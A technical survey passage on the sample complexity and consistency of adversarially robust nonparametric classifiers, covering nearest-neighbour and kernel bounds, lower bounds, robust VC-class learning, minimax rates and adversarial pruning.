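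- For 1-NN, √(ε² + ρ²) ≤ 2 − ε gives ρ ≤ 2√(1 − ε).
- For the ball-based learner, √(ε² + ρ²) ≤ 1 gives ρ ≤ √(1 − ε²).

The ratio of the two sample sizes is (4/(1 + ε))^(k/2), which is at least 2^(k/2). At ε = 0.5 and k = 10, the ball-based learner needs about 135 times as many points. The ratio holds only for plates that are large compared with ρ, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state it for plates of any size. On a small enough plate, one training point in the middle is enough for either learner, so the ratio is 1.

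The plates also show that the general condition can be stricter than necessary. At ε = 0.9 it allows a spacing of only 0.2, but 1-NN on the plates works with a spacing of 0.63. The number of samples needed still grows without limit as ε approaches r, but at the rate (r − ε)^(−k/2) rather than (r − ε)^(−k).

The ball-based learner does badly because its balls miss most of the space an adversary can reach. If a grid on a two-dimensional plate in d-dimensional space is just dense enough for balls around its points to cover the plate, those balls fill at most a fraction π/d of the region within one ball radius of the plate, by the paper's volume bound. This is about 3% in 100 dimensions. 1-NN avoids this problem because its Voronoi cells extend away from the plate in every direction until they meet cells of the other class.

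An experiment on two such plates, each 20 by 20, agrees with the direction of the theorem. With 450 training points, which put every point of the plates within distance 1 of a training point, 1-NN made no errors at any ε tested. A network trained adversarially on the same points was easy to attack at ε below 1, and even with 6,498 points it was less robust than 1-NN with 450. The set-up favours 1-NN. At this spacing the theory guarantees robustness only up to ε = 0.75, because beyond that a training point on the opposite plate could be directly across from the attacked input. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell appear to use the same grid on both plates and test at the centres of its squares, so no training point is directly across from a test input. Their result about the ball-based learner is also a worst case, because a real network does not behave arbitrarily outside the balls it trained on.

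### Margin bounds

Older work bounds the ordinary error of nearest-neighbour rules when there is a margin between the classes. According to Kontorovich and Weiss (2014), in *A Bayes consistent 1-NN classifier*, Lee-Ad Gottlieb and co-authors showed in 2010 that with a margin the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/2) rather than n^(−1/d), ignoring logarithms. Here d is the doubling dimension, which measures how many balls of half the size it takes to cover a ball. For d = 10, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data at the slower rate and four times as much at the faster rate.

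The dimension now affects the constant in front of the rate, as in N/(en). *Nearly optimal classification for semimetrics* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch, 2015) proves that even with a margin, some distributions require a sample size exponential in the density dimension, a related measure based on how many well-spaced points fit in a ball.

Their upper bound relies on sample compression. Suppose m of the n training points are enough for 1-NN to label all the others correctly. For any fixed choice of m points, a classifier with error above τ would label the other n − m correctly with probability at most (1 − τ)^(n−m). There are fewer than nᵐ ways to choose the points, so if m is small compared with n/log n, probably no choice yields a classifier that labels all the other points correctly but has error above τ. An advantage over the cell bound is that m can be counted from the training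 data, whereas N depends on the distribution's unknown support.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri point out that the literature on pruning nearest-neighbour training sets, including that of Gottlieb and Kontorovich, did not take robustness into account. But the compression argument works equally well for astuteness. Let 2r′ be the smallest distance between differently labelled training points, and suppose it exceeds 2ε. Go through the training set and keep a point only if no point kept so far is within 2(r′ − ε) of it. By the covering condition, 1-NN on the kept points is correct and robust at radius ε on every training point. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of fresh examples on which it is not is then at most

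( ln C(n, m) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m points from n. If 100 points remain out of 80,000, this guarantees an astuteness of 99% with 95% confidence. In the unit cube under ℓ∞, m is never more than N. The guarantee applies to 1-NN on the kept points, not on the full training set.

### More neighbours and kernels

Finite-sample bounds also exist for k above 1. On separated data the cells provide one directly. If k is odd and at least (k + 1)/2 training points share a cell with x, all of them are closer to x′ than any point of the other class, so they win the vote. For a cell of probability p,

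p · Pr(j of n points fall in it) = (j + 1)/(n + 1) · Pr(j + 1 of n + 1 points fall in it).

Summing over all j below (k + 1)/2 and over all cells shows that the expected probability of cells with too few points is at most N(k + 1)/(2(n + 1)). So n = 50(k + 1)N is enough for an average astuteness of 99%. In two dimensions with r = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is 20,000 points for k = 3 and 10,000 for k = 1. The sharper calculation for k = 1 gave 3,700, so part of the increase from 3,700 to 20,000 comes from looser algebra. A larger k does not improve this bound, since there are no wrong labels to outvote.

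For fixed k and noise-free labels, Wang and colleagues' threshold for n is the larger of 10,000 and c⁴/((k + 1)²p²), where p is the unknown probability of the single-label balls and c depends on d, k and the confidence level. This cannot be right for very large k, because the second quantity approaches 64/p² as k grows, so the required n would eventually be smaller than k. The cause is a sign error in the solution of a quadratic inequality. With the correct sign, the required n is of order (k + d log n)/p, which grows with k and is much smaller than the published threshold when p is small. Their theorem for k of order √(dn log n) holds at every finite n and permits noisy labels, but it contains unspecified constants, so it doesn't give a specific sample size.

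For kernel rules, where Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri have only a limit theorem, the cells give a finite bound for the Gaussian kernel on separated data. If x has a training point within ρ, that point's weight at x′ is at least proportional to exp(−(ρ + ε)²/h²). The other class has fewer than n points, each with a weight of at most exp(−(2r − ε)²/h²) on the same scale. The correct class wins if

h² ≤ ( (2r − ε)² − (ρ + ε)² ) / ln n.

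With r = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and cells of width ρ = 0.05, there are 400 cells in two dimensions. A sample of 14,800 points and a bandwidth of 0.036 then guarantee the kernel rule an average astuteness of 99%. The bandwidth must be this small so that one nearby point can outweigh all the distant ones. This makes the kernel rule behave much like 1-NN, but it needs four times as many points as 1-NN for the same guarantee.

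## Lower bounds: what no method can avoid

Some of the sample sizes that guarantee robustness for 1-NN are impractically large, such as 370 billion points in ten dimensions. A better method might need far fewer. Ruling this out requires a lower bound, meaning a distribution or family of distributions on which every learning algorithm does badly until it has seen a certain number of examples.

Early lower bounds for robust learning were about classes that overlap. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and co-authors described two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions for which a single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one (under ℓ∞) takes on the order of √d/log d examples. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, point out that gaps of this type rely on distributions where the best attainable robust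 error is larger than the best attainable ordinary error. On separated classes both errors are zero, so these results leave open whether robust learning still needs more examples there.

### Random labels on the corners of a cube

It doesn't disappear, according to a theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. The data come from the following procedure.

1. Before any sampling, toss a fair coin for each of the 2^(d−1) corners of the cube {−1, +1}^(d−1). The results form a labelling φ, which gives every corner the label +1 or −1.
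2. To produce an example, pick a corner at random and let y be its label under φ.
3. The input consists of the corner's d − 1 coordinates followed by one more coordinate, t·y, where t is a tiny positive number.

Two inputs with different labels come from different corners, so they differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. The classes are therefore r-separated under Euclidean distance with r = 1, and a perfectly robust classifier exists for every ε below 1. It rounds the first d − 1 coordinates to −1 or +1, which undoes the attack, and then looks up φ.

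Ordinary accuracy requires no training data. The sign of the last coordinate is the label, so a linear rule that reads this coordinate is always right, whatever φ is. But an adversary with ε ≥ t can set the last coordinate to 0, which leaves only the corner, so the learner has to know that corner's label.

Suppose the learner knows everything about the construction except φ. If the attacked corner occurs in the training set, we can assume that the learner labels it correctly. If it does not, its label is a coin toss that is independent of all the training data, and any prediction is wrong with probability 1/2. There are n training examples and 2^(d−1) equally likely corners, so the attacked corner is in the training set with probability at most n/2^(d−1). Averaged over labellings and training sets, the robust error is at least

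½ · (1 − n/2^(d−1)) = 1/2 − n/2^d.

With n = 50,000 and d = 23, n/2^d is 0.006, so no algorithm has an astuteness above 50.6% when averaged over labellings φ, which is about what always predicting +1 would achieve. Each algorithm therefore does this badly on at least one φ.

The bound holds for arbitrarily small perturbations, as long as t ≤ ε. With t = ε = 0.001, the classes are a thousand times further apart than the 2ε that robustness requires, yet the bound is the same. If ε < t, the adversary cannot change the sign of the last coordinate, so the linear rule is perfectly robust. We therefore cannot infer how much data robustness takes from the size of the gap between the classes alone.

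A given corner is missing from a training set of n examples with probability (1 − 2^(−(d−1)))ⁿ, and half of this probability is a slightly sharper lower bound on the error. To reach an average astuteness of 99%, every algorithm therefore needs at least 3.9 × 2^(d−1) examples. That is 16.4 million in 23 dimensions, and the number doubles with each further dimension. 1-NN reaches 99% with 19.3 million, because it is correct and robust at every corner it has seen. No other method could reduce this number by more than about 15%, so the exponential sample size on this distribution is not a weakness of 1-NN.

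With only 50,000 examples, though, 1-NN is bad at both tasks. The training set covers about 1.2% of the corners. The closest training points to an unseen corner usually differ from it in two coordinates, and often several of them tie, with random labels. Under Euclidean distance, the tiny last coordinate breaks the tie in favour of a neighbour with the correct label, if there is one, which brings ordinary accuracy to about 75%, compared with 100% for the linear rule. An adversary can easily break the tie the other way, so 1-NN withstands the attack only when all the tied neighbours have the correct label. Its astuteness is therefore about 26%, about half that of a constant classifier. Under ℓ∞, all the other corners are at distance 2 from an unseen one, so even ordinary accuracy is near 50%.

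The random labels in this example are unrealistic. The learner cannot infer a corner's label from those of neighbouring corners, whereas neighbouring images usually show similar things. The small coordinate is more realistic. It predicts the label perfectly, so an algorithm that relies on it does very well in ordinary tests, but an adversary can erase it. Prach and Lampert report that CIFAR-10 also has directions of tiny variance that help ordinary classification. Other researchers have used similar constructions to show that robust networks may have to be very large.

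### Linear classifiers on separated data

At the other extreme, a hyperplane might separate the classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a distribution linearly r-separable if some linear classifier has astuteness 1 at radius r. This is a much stronger assumption than r-separation. In the cube example, the classes are 2 apart, but the hyperplane that separates them passes within t of every input.

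For ordinary accuracy, the relevant quantity is the ratio ρ of the data's Euclidean diameter to the margin, which is the Euclidean distance from the separating hyperplane to the closest input. By a classical result, the max-margin classifier, the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest of the n training points, has an expected error of at most a constant times ρ²/n, where the constant does not depend on the dimension.

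Robust classification can require a sample size that grows with the dimension d, even when the classes are linearly separable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for every r, every ρ above 20, every learning algorithm and every sample size n, some linearly r-separable distribution with a ratio of at most ρ has an expected robust error at radius r of at least a constant times d/n. On the same distribution, the ordinary error of the max-margin classifier is of order 1/n when ρ is fixed, so with 1,000 features, robustness can take on the order of 1,000 times as much data. The result holds for Euclidean distance, for ℓ∞ and for the norms between them.

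In the line example, if ε is 0.125, exactly half the gap between the two intervals, only the boundary at 0.375 is perfectly robust, and the learner must see points very close to both ends of the gap to locate it. In d dimensions the robust hyperplane is again unique, but a hyperplane can tilt in many directions. The learner needs points near the edge of the data to determine the tilt in each direction, and it would not need these points if the classifier only had to be accurate.

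An argument by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal in 2018 had already implied a lower bound of order d/n for robust linear classification. It left open whether ordinary learning was just as hard on the distribution used for the bound, in which case robustness would not have added any difficulty.

The lower bound depends on requiring robustness at the largest possible radius. If the data are linearly (r + γ)-separable and the adversary still has radius r, a version of the perceptron by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has an expected robust error of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. The algorithm starts with the weight vector w = 0 and goes through the training set once. For each example (x, y), it uses a closed-form formula to find the point z within r of x that w classifies worst. If w misclassifies z, the algorithm adds y·z to w.

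The bound doesn't depend on the dimension because all the points z lie on the correct side of some hyperplane by a margin of at least γ. The classical analysis of the perceptron shows that it makes at most about (Δ/γ)² corrections on such points, in any number of dimensions, so its average error rate over n examples is at most about Δ²/(γ²n). The margin γ plays the same role here as in r-consistency and the 1-NN bounds, and the bound again becomes useless as γ goes to zero.

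The same algorithm works for kernel classifiers, which predict by a sum of terms yᵢK(xᵢ, x) over stored points. When it misclassifies a perturbed example, it stores that example instead of the original. The bound has the same form, with the margin measured in the space that the kernel maps the data to, but there is no longer a general formula for the worst perturbation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have no lower bound for this case.

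### Classes of bounded VC dimension

The VC dimension is the standard measure of how restricted a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that members of the class can label in every possible way, which is d + 1 for linear classifiers in d dimensions. In ordinary learning, if some member of a class with VC dimension v makes no errors, then reaching an error of τ takes on the order of v/τ examples in the worst case, ignoring the dependence on the confidence level.

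For robust learning the best upper bound was long exponential in v. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, bring it down to the ordinary rate. For any class of VC dimension v and any rule about which perturbations the adversary may use, their learner's robust error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

R* + C·( √( R*(v + log(1/δ))/n ) + (v + log(1/δ))/n ),

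where R* is the lowest robust error of any classifier in the class and C is a universal constant. An adversary who may not move anything is a special case, so the known lower bounds for ordinary learning apply and the result cannot be improved by more than a constant. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved the same rate slightly earlier for the case R* = 0, by a different route.

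Both learners use a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version takes every possible subset of the training examples, finds a classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on each subset, and gives each of these classifiers an equal vote. The classifier produced by the vote may fall outside the class. Robust learning sometimes requires this, because Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that no algorithm can robustly learn a certain class of VC dimension 1 if its output must belong to the class. Each voting classifier may mislabel some point within the adversary's reach of a typical input, but different classifiers mislabel different points, so most of them are right at any one point.

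When R* = 0, we can prove this by leaving out one training example at a time and checking whether the vote trained on the others is robustly correct on it. Suppose this check fails for q of the n examples. For each such example i, let zᵢ be a perturbed input that the vote trained without i mislabels.

1. At least half of the subsets without example i produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ, and these are at least a quarter of all subsets. The average subset is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the chosen inputs. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets are wrong at q/5 or more of them.
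2. A subset that contains example i cannot be wrong at zᵢ, because its classifier is robustly correct on everything it was trained on. A particular pattern of q/5 or more errors can thus come only from subsets that omit all the examples concerned, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.
3. When q is larger than v, a class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns on q points. So 1/16 ≤ (eq/v)^v · 2^(−q/5), which is false once q reaches 60v.

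The vote therefore fails on at most 60v of the n examples. Each removed example can serve as a fresh test example, so the expected robust error is at most 60v/n.

Robustness can require no extra examples here and exponentially many on the cube because the theorem compares robust and ordinary learning of the *same* class. On the cube, ordinary accuracy needs only the rule that reads the last coordinate, and the class containing just that rule has a VC dimension of 0. This rule is useless against an adversary with ε > t, so R* for the class is 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Allowing all linear classifiers would not help. In 23 dimensions a hyperplane can split the corners in fewer than 2^484 ways, but there are 2^4,194,304 labellings, and for nearly all of these no linear classifier has an astuteness above 51%. To make R* zero for every φ, the class must contain a classifier for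 every labelling of the corners. Its VC dimension is then 2^(d−1), or 4.2 million for d = 23, and the theorem requires millions of examples, as the lower bound does.

The theorem is also consistent with the result for linear classifiers. Their VC dimension is d + 1, so the theorem gives a robust error of order d/n even when ε is exactly r, which matches the lower bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Ordinary learning is faster on the distributions used in that bound only because it can use the margin, which VC dimension does not reflect.

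For the nonparametric rules in the earlier sections, the theorem mostly confirms the result of the cell argument. Suppose the data are r-separated in the unit cube, and the cube is divided into N cells of width 2(r − ε), as before. No cell can contain attacked inputs from both classes, so a classifier that is constant on each cell can be robustly correct everywhere. The class of all such classifiers has VC dimension N, so its robust error is of order N/n. 1-NN achieves the same order without knowing r or searching over subsets.

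The vote also takes a lot of computation. Montasser measures this by how many times a learner must solve the problem of finding the classifier with the fewest robust errors on a given sample. For his own method, that number is proportional to the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the class with the roles of points and classifiers exchanged. The dual VC dimension equals d for hyperplanes through the origin, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. For such classes, he proves that an algorithm that solves the problem fewer times can end up with a robust error above 1/5, with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. Ordinary learning can reach the optimal rate with a vote of only three classifiers.

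### Classes that touch

In the settings so far, a perfectly robust classifier existed, and the only question was how much data was needed to find one. When the classes meet, even a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution has some robust error. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) quantify this error in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* for Euclidean perturbations of inputs in [0, 1]ᵈ.

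They measure everything from the ordinary error of the Bayes classifier. Let E_ε(f) be the robust error of f at radius ε minus this baseline, so that E₀(f) is the usual excess error. Let B_ε(f) be the probability that a fresh input has a point within ε that f labels differently, or in other words that it lies near the decision boundary of f. For every classifier and every distribution,

½·(E₀(f) + B_ε(f)) ≤ E_ε(f) ≤ E₀(f) + B_ε(f).

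We can check this one input at a time. Let m(x) = |η(x) − 1/2|, so that the Bayes classifier errs at x with probability 1/2 − m(x). If f assigns only one label within ε of x, the adversary cannot change the prediction, and the excess is the ordinary one, either 0 or 2m(x). If f assigns both labels within ε of x, the adversary can always force an error, so the error is 1 and the excess is 1/2 + m(x), which is between 1/2 and 1. Such an input contributes 1 to B_ε. Averaging over inputs gives the two inequalities.

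A classifier thus has two ways to lose, by disagreeing with the Bayes classifier or by having a boundary where there are many data. The second is unavoidable under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, which are these:

- *Smoothness β.* For β up to 1, the assumption is that |η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L·dist(x, x′)^β for some constant L. At β = 1 the probability of a label changes at a bounded rate, and smaller values allow rougher functions. Values above 1 put similar conditions on derivatives.
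- *Margin exponent α.* The probability that |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ u is at most a constant times u^α, for every u > 0. A larger α means that fewer inputs are close to a toss-up.
- *Full support.* The inputs have a density on the whole cube, bounded above and bounded away from zero.

The last assumption excludes separated classes, which need an empty region between them. Here η is continuous and there are data everywhere, so if η crosses 1/2, it does so where there are data. The attack term below is therefore not a lower bound for separated data, where it is zero whenever ε is at most r.

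For the best learning algorithm and the worst distribution that satisfies the assumptions, E_ε is, up to constants, a sum of two terms. The statistical term is n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), the classical rate for ordinary classification. The attack term contains ε but not n, and when αβ < 1 it is

ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

When αβ > 1 it is simply ε. (In between, at αβ = 1, it is ε for β ≤ 1 and ε·log(e/ε) for larger β.)

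For β = 1, α = 1/2 and d = 2, the sum is n^(−3/8) + ε^(3/4), where the first term is statistical and the second is due to the attack. The terms are equal at ε = n^(−1/2), which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples. An attack weaker than this does not change the order of the error. At ε = 0.1, the attack term is 0.18, and the statistical term equals it at n = 100. With a million examples, the statistical term falls to 0.006, but the total stays near 0.18. These figures set all constants to 1, so only their proportions are meaningful.

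More data can't reduce the attack term because the r-optimal classifier, the benchmark for r-consistency, pays it too.

The theorem also covers functions that are smoother in some coordinates than in others. The statistical term then depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, while the attack term depends only on the smallest value. If one of the two coordinates in the example has smoothness 3 instead of 1, the statistical term improves to n^(−0.45), but the attack term remains ε^(3/4).

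### Erasing or keeping a thin region

The exponent 3/4 comes from a choice the classifier must make wherever the more likely label changes briefly and then changes back. Suppose the function η dips below 1/2 in a strip of width h. Smoothness limits the depth of the dip to about h^β.

If the classifier labels the strip like its surroundings, it disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a region of width h where η differs from 1/2 by about h^β, which adds about h^(β+1) to the error. If it keeps the strip, there is a boundary on each side, and the inputs within ε of a boundary are vulnerable, which adds about ε. So each strip adds at least about the smaller of h^(β+1) and ε. The worst strips for the learner have h = ε^(1/(β+1)), where the two are equal, and narrower strips add less error when they are labelled like their surroundings.

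The margin condition limits the number of strips. They all lie where η is within about h^β of 1/2, a region with probability at most about h^(αβ), so there are at most about h^(αβ−1) of them. Multiplying by ε gives the attack term. In the example with β = 1 and α = 1/2, the worst strips for an attack of size 0.01 have width 0.1. About three of them fit, and each adds 0.01 to the error whether the classifier erases it or keeps it, for a total of about 0.03.

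The earlier example, in which the label probability oscillates around 1/2 with a period of r/2, is an extreme case. The Bayes classifier changes its prediction from each strip to the next, while a constant classifier predicts the same label on all of them.

Zhang and colleagues attain the optimal rate with a rule that divides the space into boxes, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box, and predicts +1 where the polynomial is at least 1/2. The box width is of order n^(−1/(2β+d)) or ε^(1/(β+1)), whichever is larger. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.04 in the same example, the best width is 0.1 for ordinary accuracy and 0.2 for robustness, so the robust rule deliberately smooths away details that the data could resolve. In practice β is unknown, so they choose the width by measuring robust error on held-out examples, and they prove that this usually keeps the optimal rate.

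Regression under attack is easier in this respect. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, also find a sum of a standard statistical rate and an attack term, but there the boxes need only be about as wide as the attack radius. A small change in the input changes a smooth function's value only slightly, whereas in classification any change that crosses the boundary causes a full error.

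### The price in ordinary accuracy

Erasing strips makes the classifier less accurate when nobody attacks. Zhang and colleagues calculate the best robust error subject to a limit b on the ordinary excess error, for β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1. The limit determines how narrow a strip the classifier may erase. In the example, erasing all strips of width h costs about h^(3/2) in ordinary accuracy, so it can afford h = b^(2/3), and the boundaries of the strips it keeps then cost ε/√h. At ε = 0.01, with constants again set to 1:

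| Allowed ordinary excess error | Width of strips erased | Attack term | Examples needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 215,000 |
| 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 10,000 |

The curve is flat outside this range. The attack term gets no worse when the limit falls below 0.001, because the vulnerable zones of neighbouring boundaries already overlap, and no better when the limit rises above 0.032.

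Over a range of attack radii, no algorithm achieves both the optimal ordinary rate and the optimal robust rate, but the conflict can be mild. In Zhang and colleagues' example, with one dimension and ε = n^(−1/2), achieving the optimal ordinary rate multiplies the excess robust error by a factor of order n^(1/24). If the constant is 1, this factor reaches 2 only at about 17 million examples.

Their simulations show the pattern the theory predicts. With 3,000 examples, and when the true distribution is used to choose among fitted classifiers, the excess robust error stays nearly constant while the limit is small, then falls and levels off as the limit grows. In another simulation, with 400 examples, choosing the box width by robust rather than ordinary validation error helps more as ε grows and reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly.

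They also compare their method with four others on a breast cancer dataset of 569 cases, using three features rescaled to [0, 1]. Its test error averages 6.4% over attack radii from 0 to 0.08 and 100 random splits. Two neural networks with adversarial training average 6.8% and 7.0%, k-NN after adversarial pruning averages 8.9%, and a modified 1-NN rule by Wang and colleagues averages 9.6%. The method's lead over the networks amounts to about half a case in each test set of 114. Both nearest-neighbour rules have higher errors than the method at every radius, but this test uses only three features, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of pixels in an image.

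## Adversarial pruning when the classes overlap

If differently labelled inputs lie within 2r of each other, no classifier can be correct and robust on all of them, so a learning rule needs a different target. The Bayes classifier is the obvious candidate, but its astuteness can be very low. In the example of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri with oscillating labels, it is 0, although a constant classifier reaches 1/2. Written out, the label probability is η(x) = 1/2 + ½ sin(4πx/r) on [0, 1], and the Bayes classifier is right about 82% of the time. (Their formula lacks the second ½, without which η would exceed 1.)

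Something similar can happen without any noise. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], those between 0.35 and 0.65 are negative, and the rest are positive. The Bayes classifier has accuracy 1, but with r = 0.1 the adversary can move any input that lies within 0.1 of a boundary to the other side, so its astuteness is 0.6. A classifier that always predicts positive has astuteness 0.7.

### The r-optimal classifier

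Yang and colleagues define the r-optimal classifier through two sets of inputs, S⁺ and S⁻. Every point of S⁺ must be more than 2r from every point of S⁻. Among all such pairs, choose one that maximises

P(x ∈ S⁺ and y = +1) + P(x ∈ S⁻ and y = −1).

The classifier predicts +1 at every point within r of S⁺, −1 at every point within r of S⁻, and an arbitrary label elsewhere. When r = 0, it is the Bayes classifier. Assuming that a best pair exists, we can prove in four steps that no classifier has higher astuteness at radius r.

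1. For any classifier f, let R⁺ be the set of inputs x such that f predicts +1 everywhere within r of x, and define R⁻ in the same way for −1. The astuteness of f is then P(x ∈ R⁺ and y = +1) + P(x ∈ R⁻ and y = −1).
2. R⁺ and R⁻ are more than 2r apart. If a point of R⁺ and a point of R⁻ were closer, their midpoint would be within r of both, and f would have to give it both labels.
3. R⁺ and R⁻ are therefore one of the pairs we could have chosen, so the astuteness of f is at most the maximum.
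4. The r-optimal classifier reaches this maximum. No point is within r of both S⁺ and S⁻, so its definition is consistent, and it is robust at radius r on every input in the two sets.

In the example with the negative strip, a classifier that keeps the strip is not robust on an interval of width 2r around each of the strip's two boundaries, or 4r in total. A classifier that erases the strip is wrong only on the strip itself. The r-optimal classifier therefore erases any strip narrower than 4r, including this one, whose width of 0.3 is less than 4r = 0.4.

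For the oscillating labels, a classifier that switches its prediction once is not robust on an interval of width 2r, which lowers its astuteness by r. A well-placed switch recovers at most r/(2π), or about 0.16r, and further switches lower astuteness more. If [0, 1] contains a whole number of periods, as it does for r = 0.1, the constant classifier is r-optimal.

### Deleting the fewest points

We can't compute S⁺ and S⁻ without knowing the distribution, but adversarial pruning solves the same problem on the training set by counting points instead of measuring probability.

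1. Join every two training points that have different labels and are at most 2r apart.
2. Find the smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every join. In graph theory this is a minimum vertex cover.
3. Delete these points.
4. Train any nonparametric rule on the rest.

In a one-dimensional example with r = 0.1, the positive training points are at 0, 0.12 and 0.35 and the negative ones are at 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70. The negative point at 0.30 is within 0.2 of the positive points at 0.12 and 0.35. No other oppositely labeled points are that close, so deleting 0.30 is enough. Before pruning, the 1-NN rule has boundaries at 0.21, 0.325 and 0.475, and it is correct and robust at radius 0.1 on only three of the six training points. After pruning, only the boundary at 0.475 is left, and the rule is correct and robust on all five remaining points. No classifier could be correct and robust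 on all six, because 0.30 and 0.35 have opposite labels and are less than 0.2 apart.

With two classes, every join connects a positive point to a negative one, which makes the smallest cover easy to compute. A matching is a set of joined pairs that share no points. Any cover must contain at least one point from each pair in a matching, so it can't be smaller than the largest matching. By a theorem of Dénes Kőnig, the smallest cover and the largest matching are the same size when all joins run between two groups.

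To get the cover from a largest matching, we start at the positive points outside the matching. We go from positives to negatives along any join, and from negatives back to positives only along matched pairs. We then delete the negatives we reached and the positives we did not. In the example, we can match 0.12 with 0.30, so we start at the unmatched positives, 0 and 0.35. From 0.35 we reach 0.30, and from there 0.12. We have now reached all three positives and one negative, 0.30, so we delete only that point.

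The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds a largest matching in time of order m√n for n points and m joins. Yang and colleagues say that the joins are usually sparse when r is small. If their number is proportional to n, the running time grows like n^1.5. When r is large, the number of joins can approach n²/4, and the algorithm becomes much slower.

With three or more classes, finding the smallest cover is NP-hard. A greedy method picks any remaining join, deletes both ends, and repeats until no joins are left. The chosen joins have no point in common, and every cover must contain at least one end of each, so the greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. If the best solution deletes 30% of the data, the greedy one may delete 60%, though the remaining points are separated in both cases.

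The smallest cover need not be unique. If we lower r to 0.05 in the example, only 0.30 and 0.35 are joined, and we may delete either one. The 1-NN boundary is then at 0.475 or 0.21, so the predictions for points between these values depend on how the algorithm breaks the tie.

### Consistency after pruning

Yang and colleagues argued informally that a rule trained on the pruned set should approximate the r-optimal classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved this in the limit of infinite data. Their theorem for separated classes does not apply directly, because pruning uses the labels. This makes the weights of the combined procedure depend on the labels, so the procedure is not a weight function as defined earlier.

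Write x₁, …, xₘ for the points that pruning keeps, and W_b(x′) for the total weight that the rule, trained on these points, gives to those more than b away from x′. The theorem requires that for every 0 < a < b,

E [ (1/m) Σᵢ sup { W_b(x′) : dist(xᵢ, x′) ≤ a } ] → 0 as n → ∞.

This condition is the same as the earlier one, except that the average is over the kept points rather than fresh inputs. If it holds, pruning followed by the rule is r-consistent. By two corollaries, pruned k-NN and pruned kernel rules are r-consistent on every distribution, under the same requirements as for separated classes.

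For k-NN, k/n must tend to 0. k = 1 meets this condition, so it is enough even when labels are noisy. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong on the two intervals [0, 0.25) and (0.5, 1]. Without pruning, the astuteness of 1-NN tends to 0 at every positive radius. Pruning at r = 0.1 removes the wrong labels, because they are outnumbered in every neighbourhood, and astuteness at any radius below 0.1 then approaches 0.9, the best possible value. Histograms gain less from pruning, and on the noise-free intervals their astuteness stays at 0.8 because there is nothing to prune.

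In the proof, the kept points first take the place of the distribution.

1. *Kept points.* Give each of the m kept points probability 1/m. This distribution is r-separated, even if the original one was not. The condition on the weights ensures that for almost every kept point, training points more than r away have less than a third of the weight anywhere within r − γ of it. All kept points of the other class are among these faraway points. The classifier is therefore correct and robust at radius r − γ on almost all kept points, which make up a fraction m/n of the training set.
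2. *The best classifier.* Consider the r-optimal classifier of the true distribution, and the training examples on which it is correct and robust at radius r. By the midpoint argument, no two of them are joined. There are at most m of them, since pruning keeps the largest such set. Their share of the training set approaches A*_r, the best possible astuteness, so m/n is at least about A*_r.
3. *Fresh inputs.* Cover almost all of the data with finitely many balls of radius γ. If the classifier is correct and robust at radius r − γ on a training point, it gives the same label to that point's whole ball and is robust there at radius r − 3γ. With s balls, there are at most 2ˢ ways to choose which ones the classifier labels positive. For large n, the observed frequency of correct labels is close to the true probability for all these choices at once, so the result carries over from the training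 set to fresh inputs.

The proof shows only that pruning keeps enough points, not that those points lie in S⁺ and S⁻, so the theorem holds despite ties. With the oscillating labels, pruning may keep only positives from one sample and only negatives from the next, but both resulting classifiers have the optimal astuteness of 1/2.

For k-NN, the condition holds because pruning never deletes more than half of the data. Deleting the whole smaller class would remove every join, so the number of kept points, m, is at least n/2, and k/m tends to 0 whenever k/n does. Most of the kept points then lie in balls that contain more than k kept points, so their k nearest neighbours are all close.

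### An earlier method that keeps confident labels

Before adversarial pruning existed, Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest separated subset, but rejected the idea because it had "poor stability properties even for large n". They instead designed a modified 1-NN rule that first identifies points it must not delete.

The rule takes a vote among the

k = 3 ln(2n/δ)/Δ²

nearest neighbours of each training point. If the share of positive labels is within Δ of 1/2, the vote gives no answer. The rule protects a training point if the vote agrees with its label and gives the same answer at every other training point within r. It then keeps the largest separated subset that contains all the protected points and runs 1-NN on it. In their experiments, with n = 2,000, Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, k is 157 and more than 95% of the neighbours must agree. With Δ = 0.1, the formula would require 3,179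 neighbours, which is more than the whole training set.

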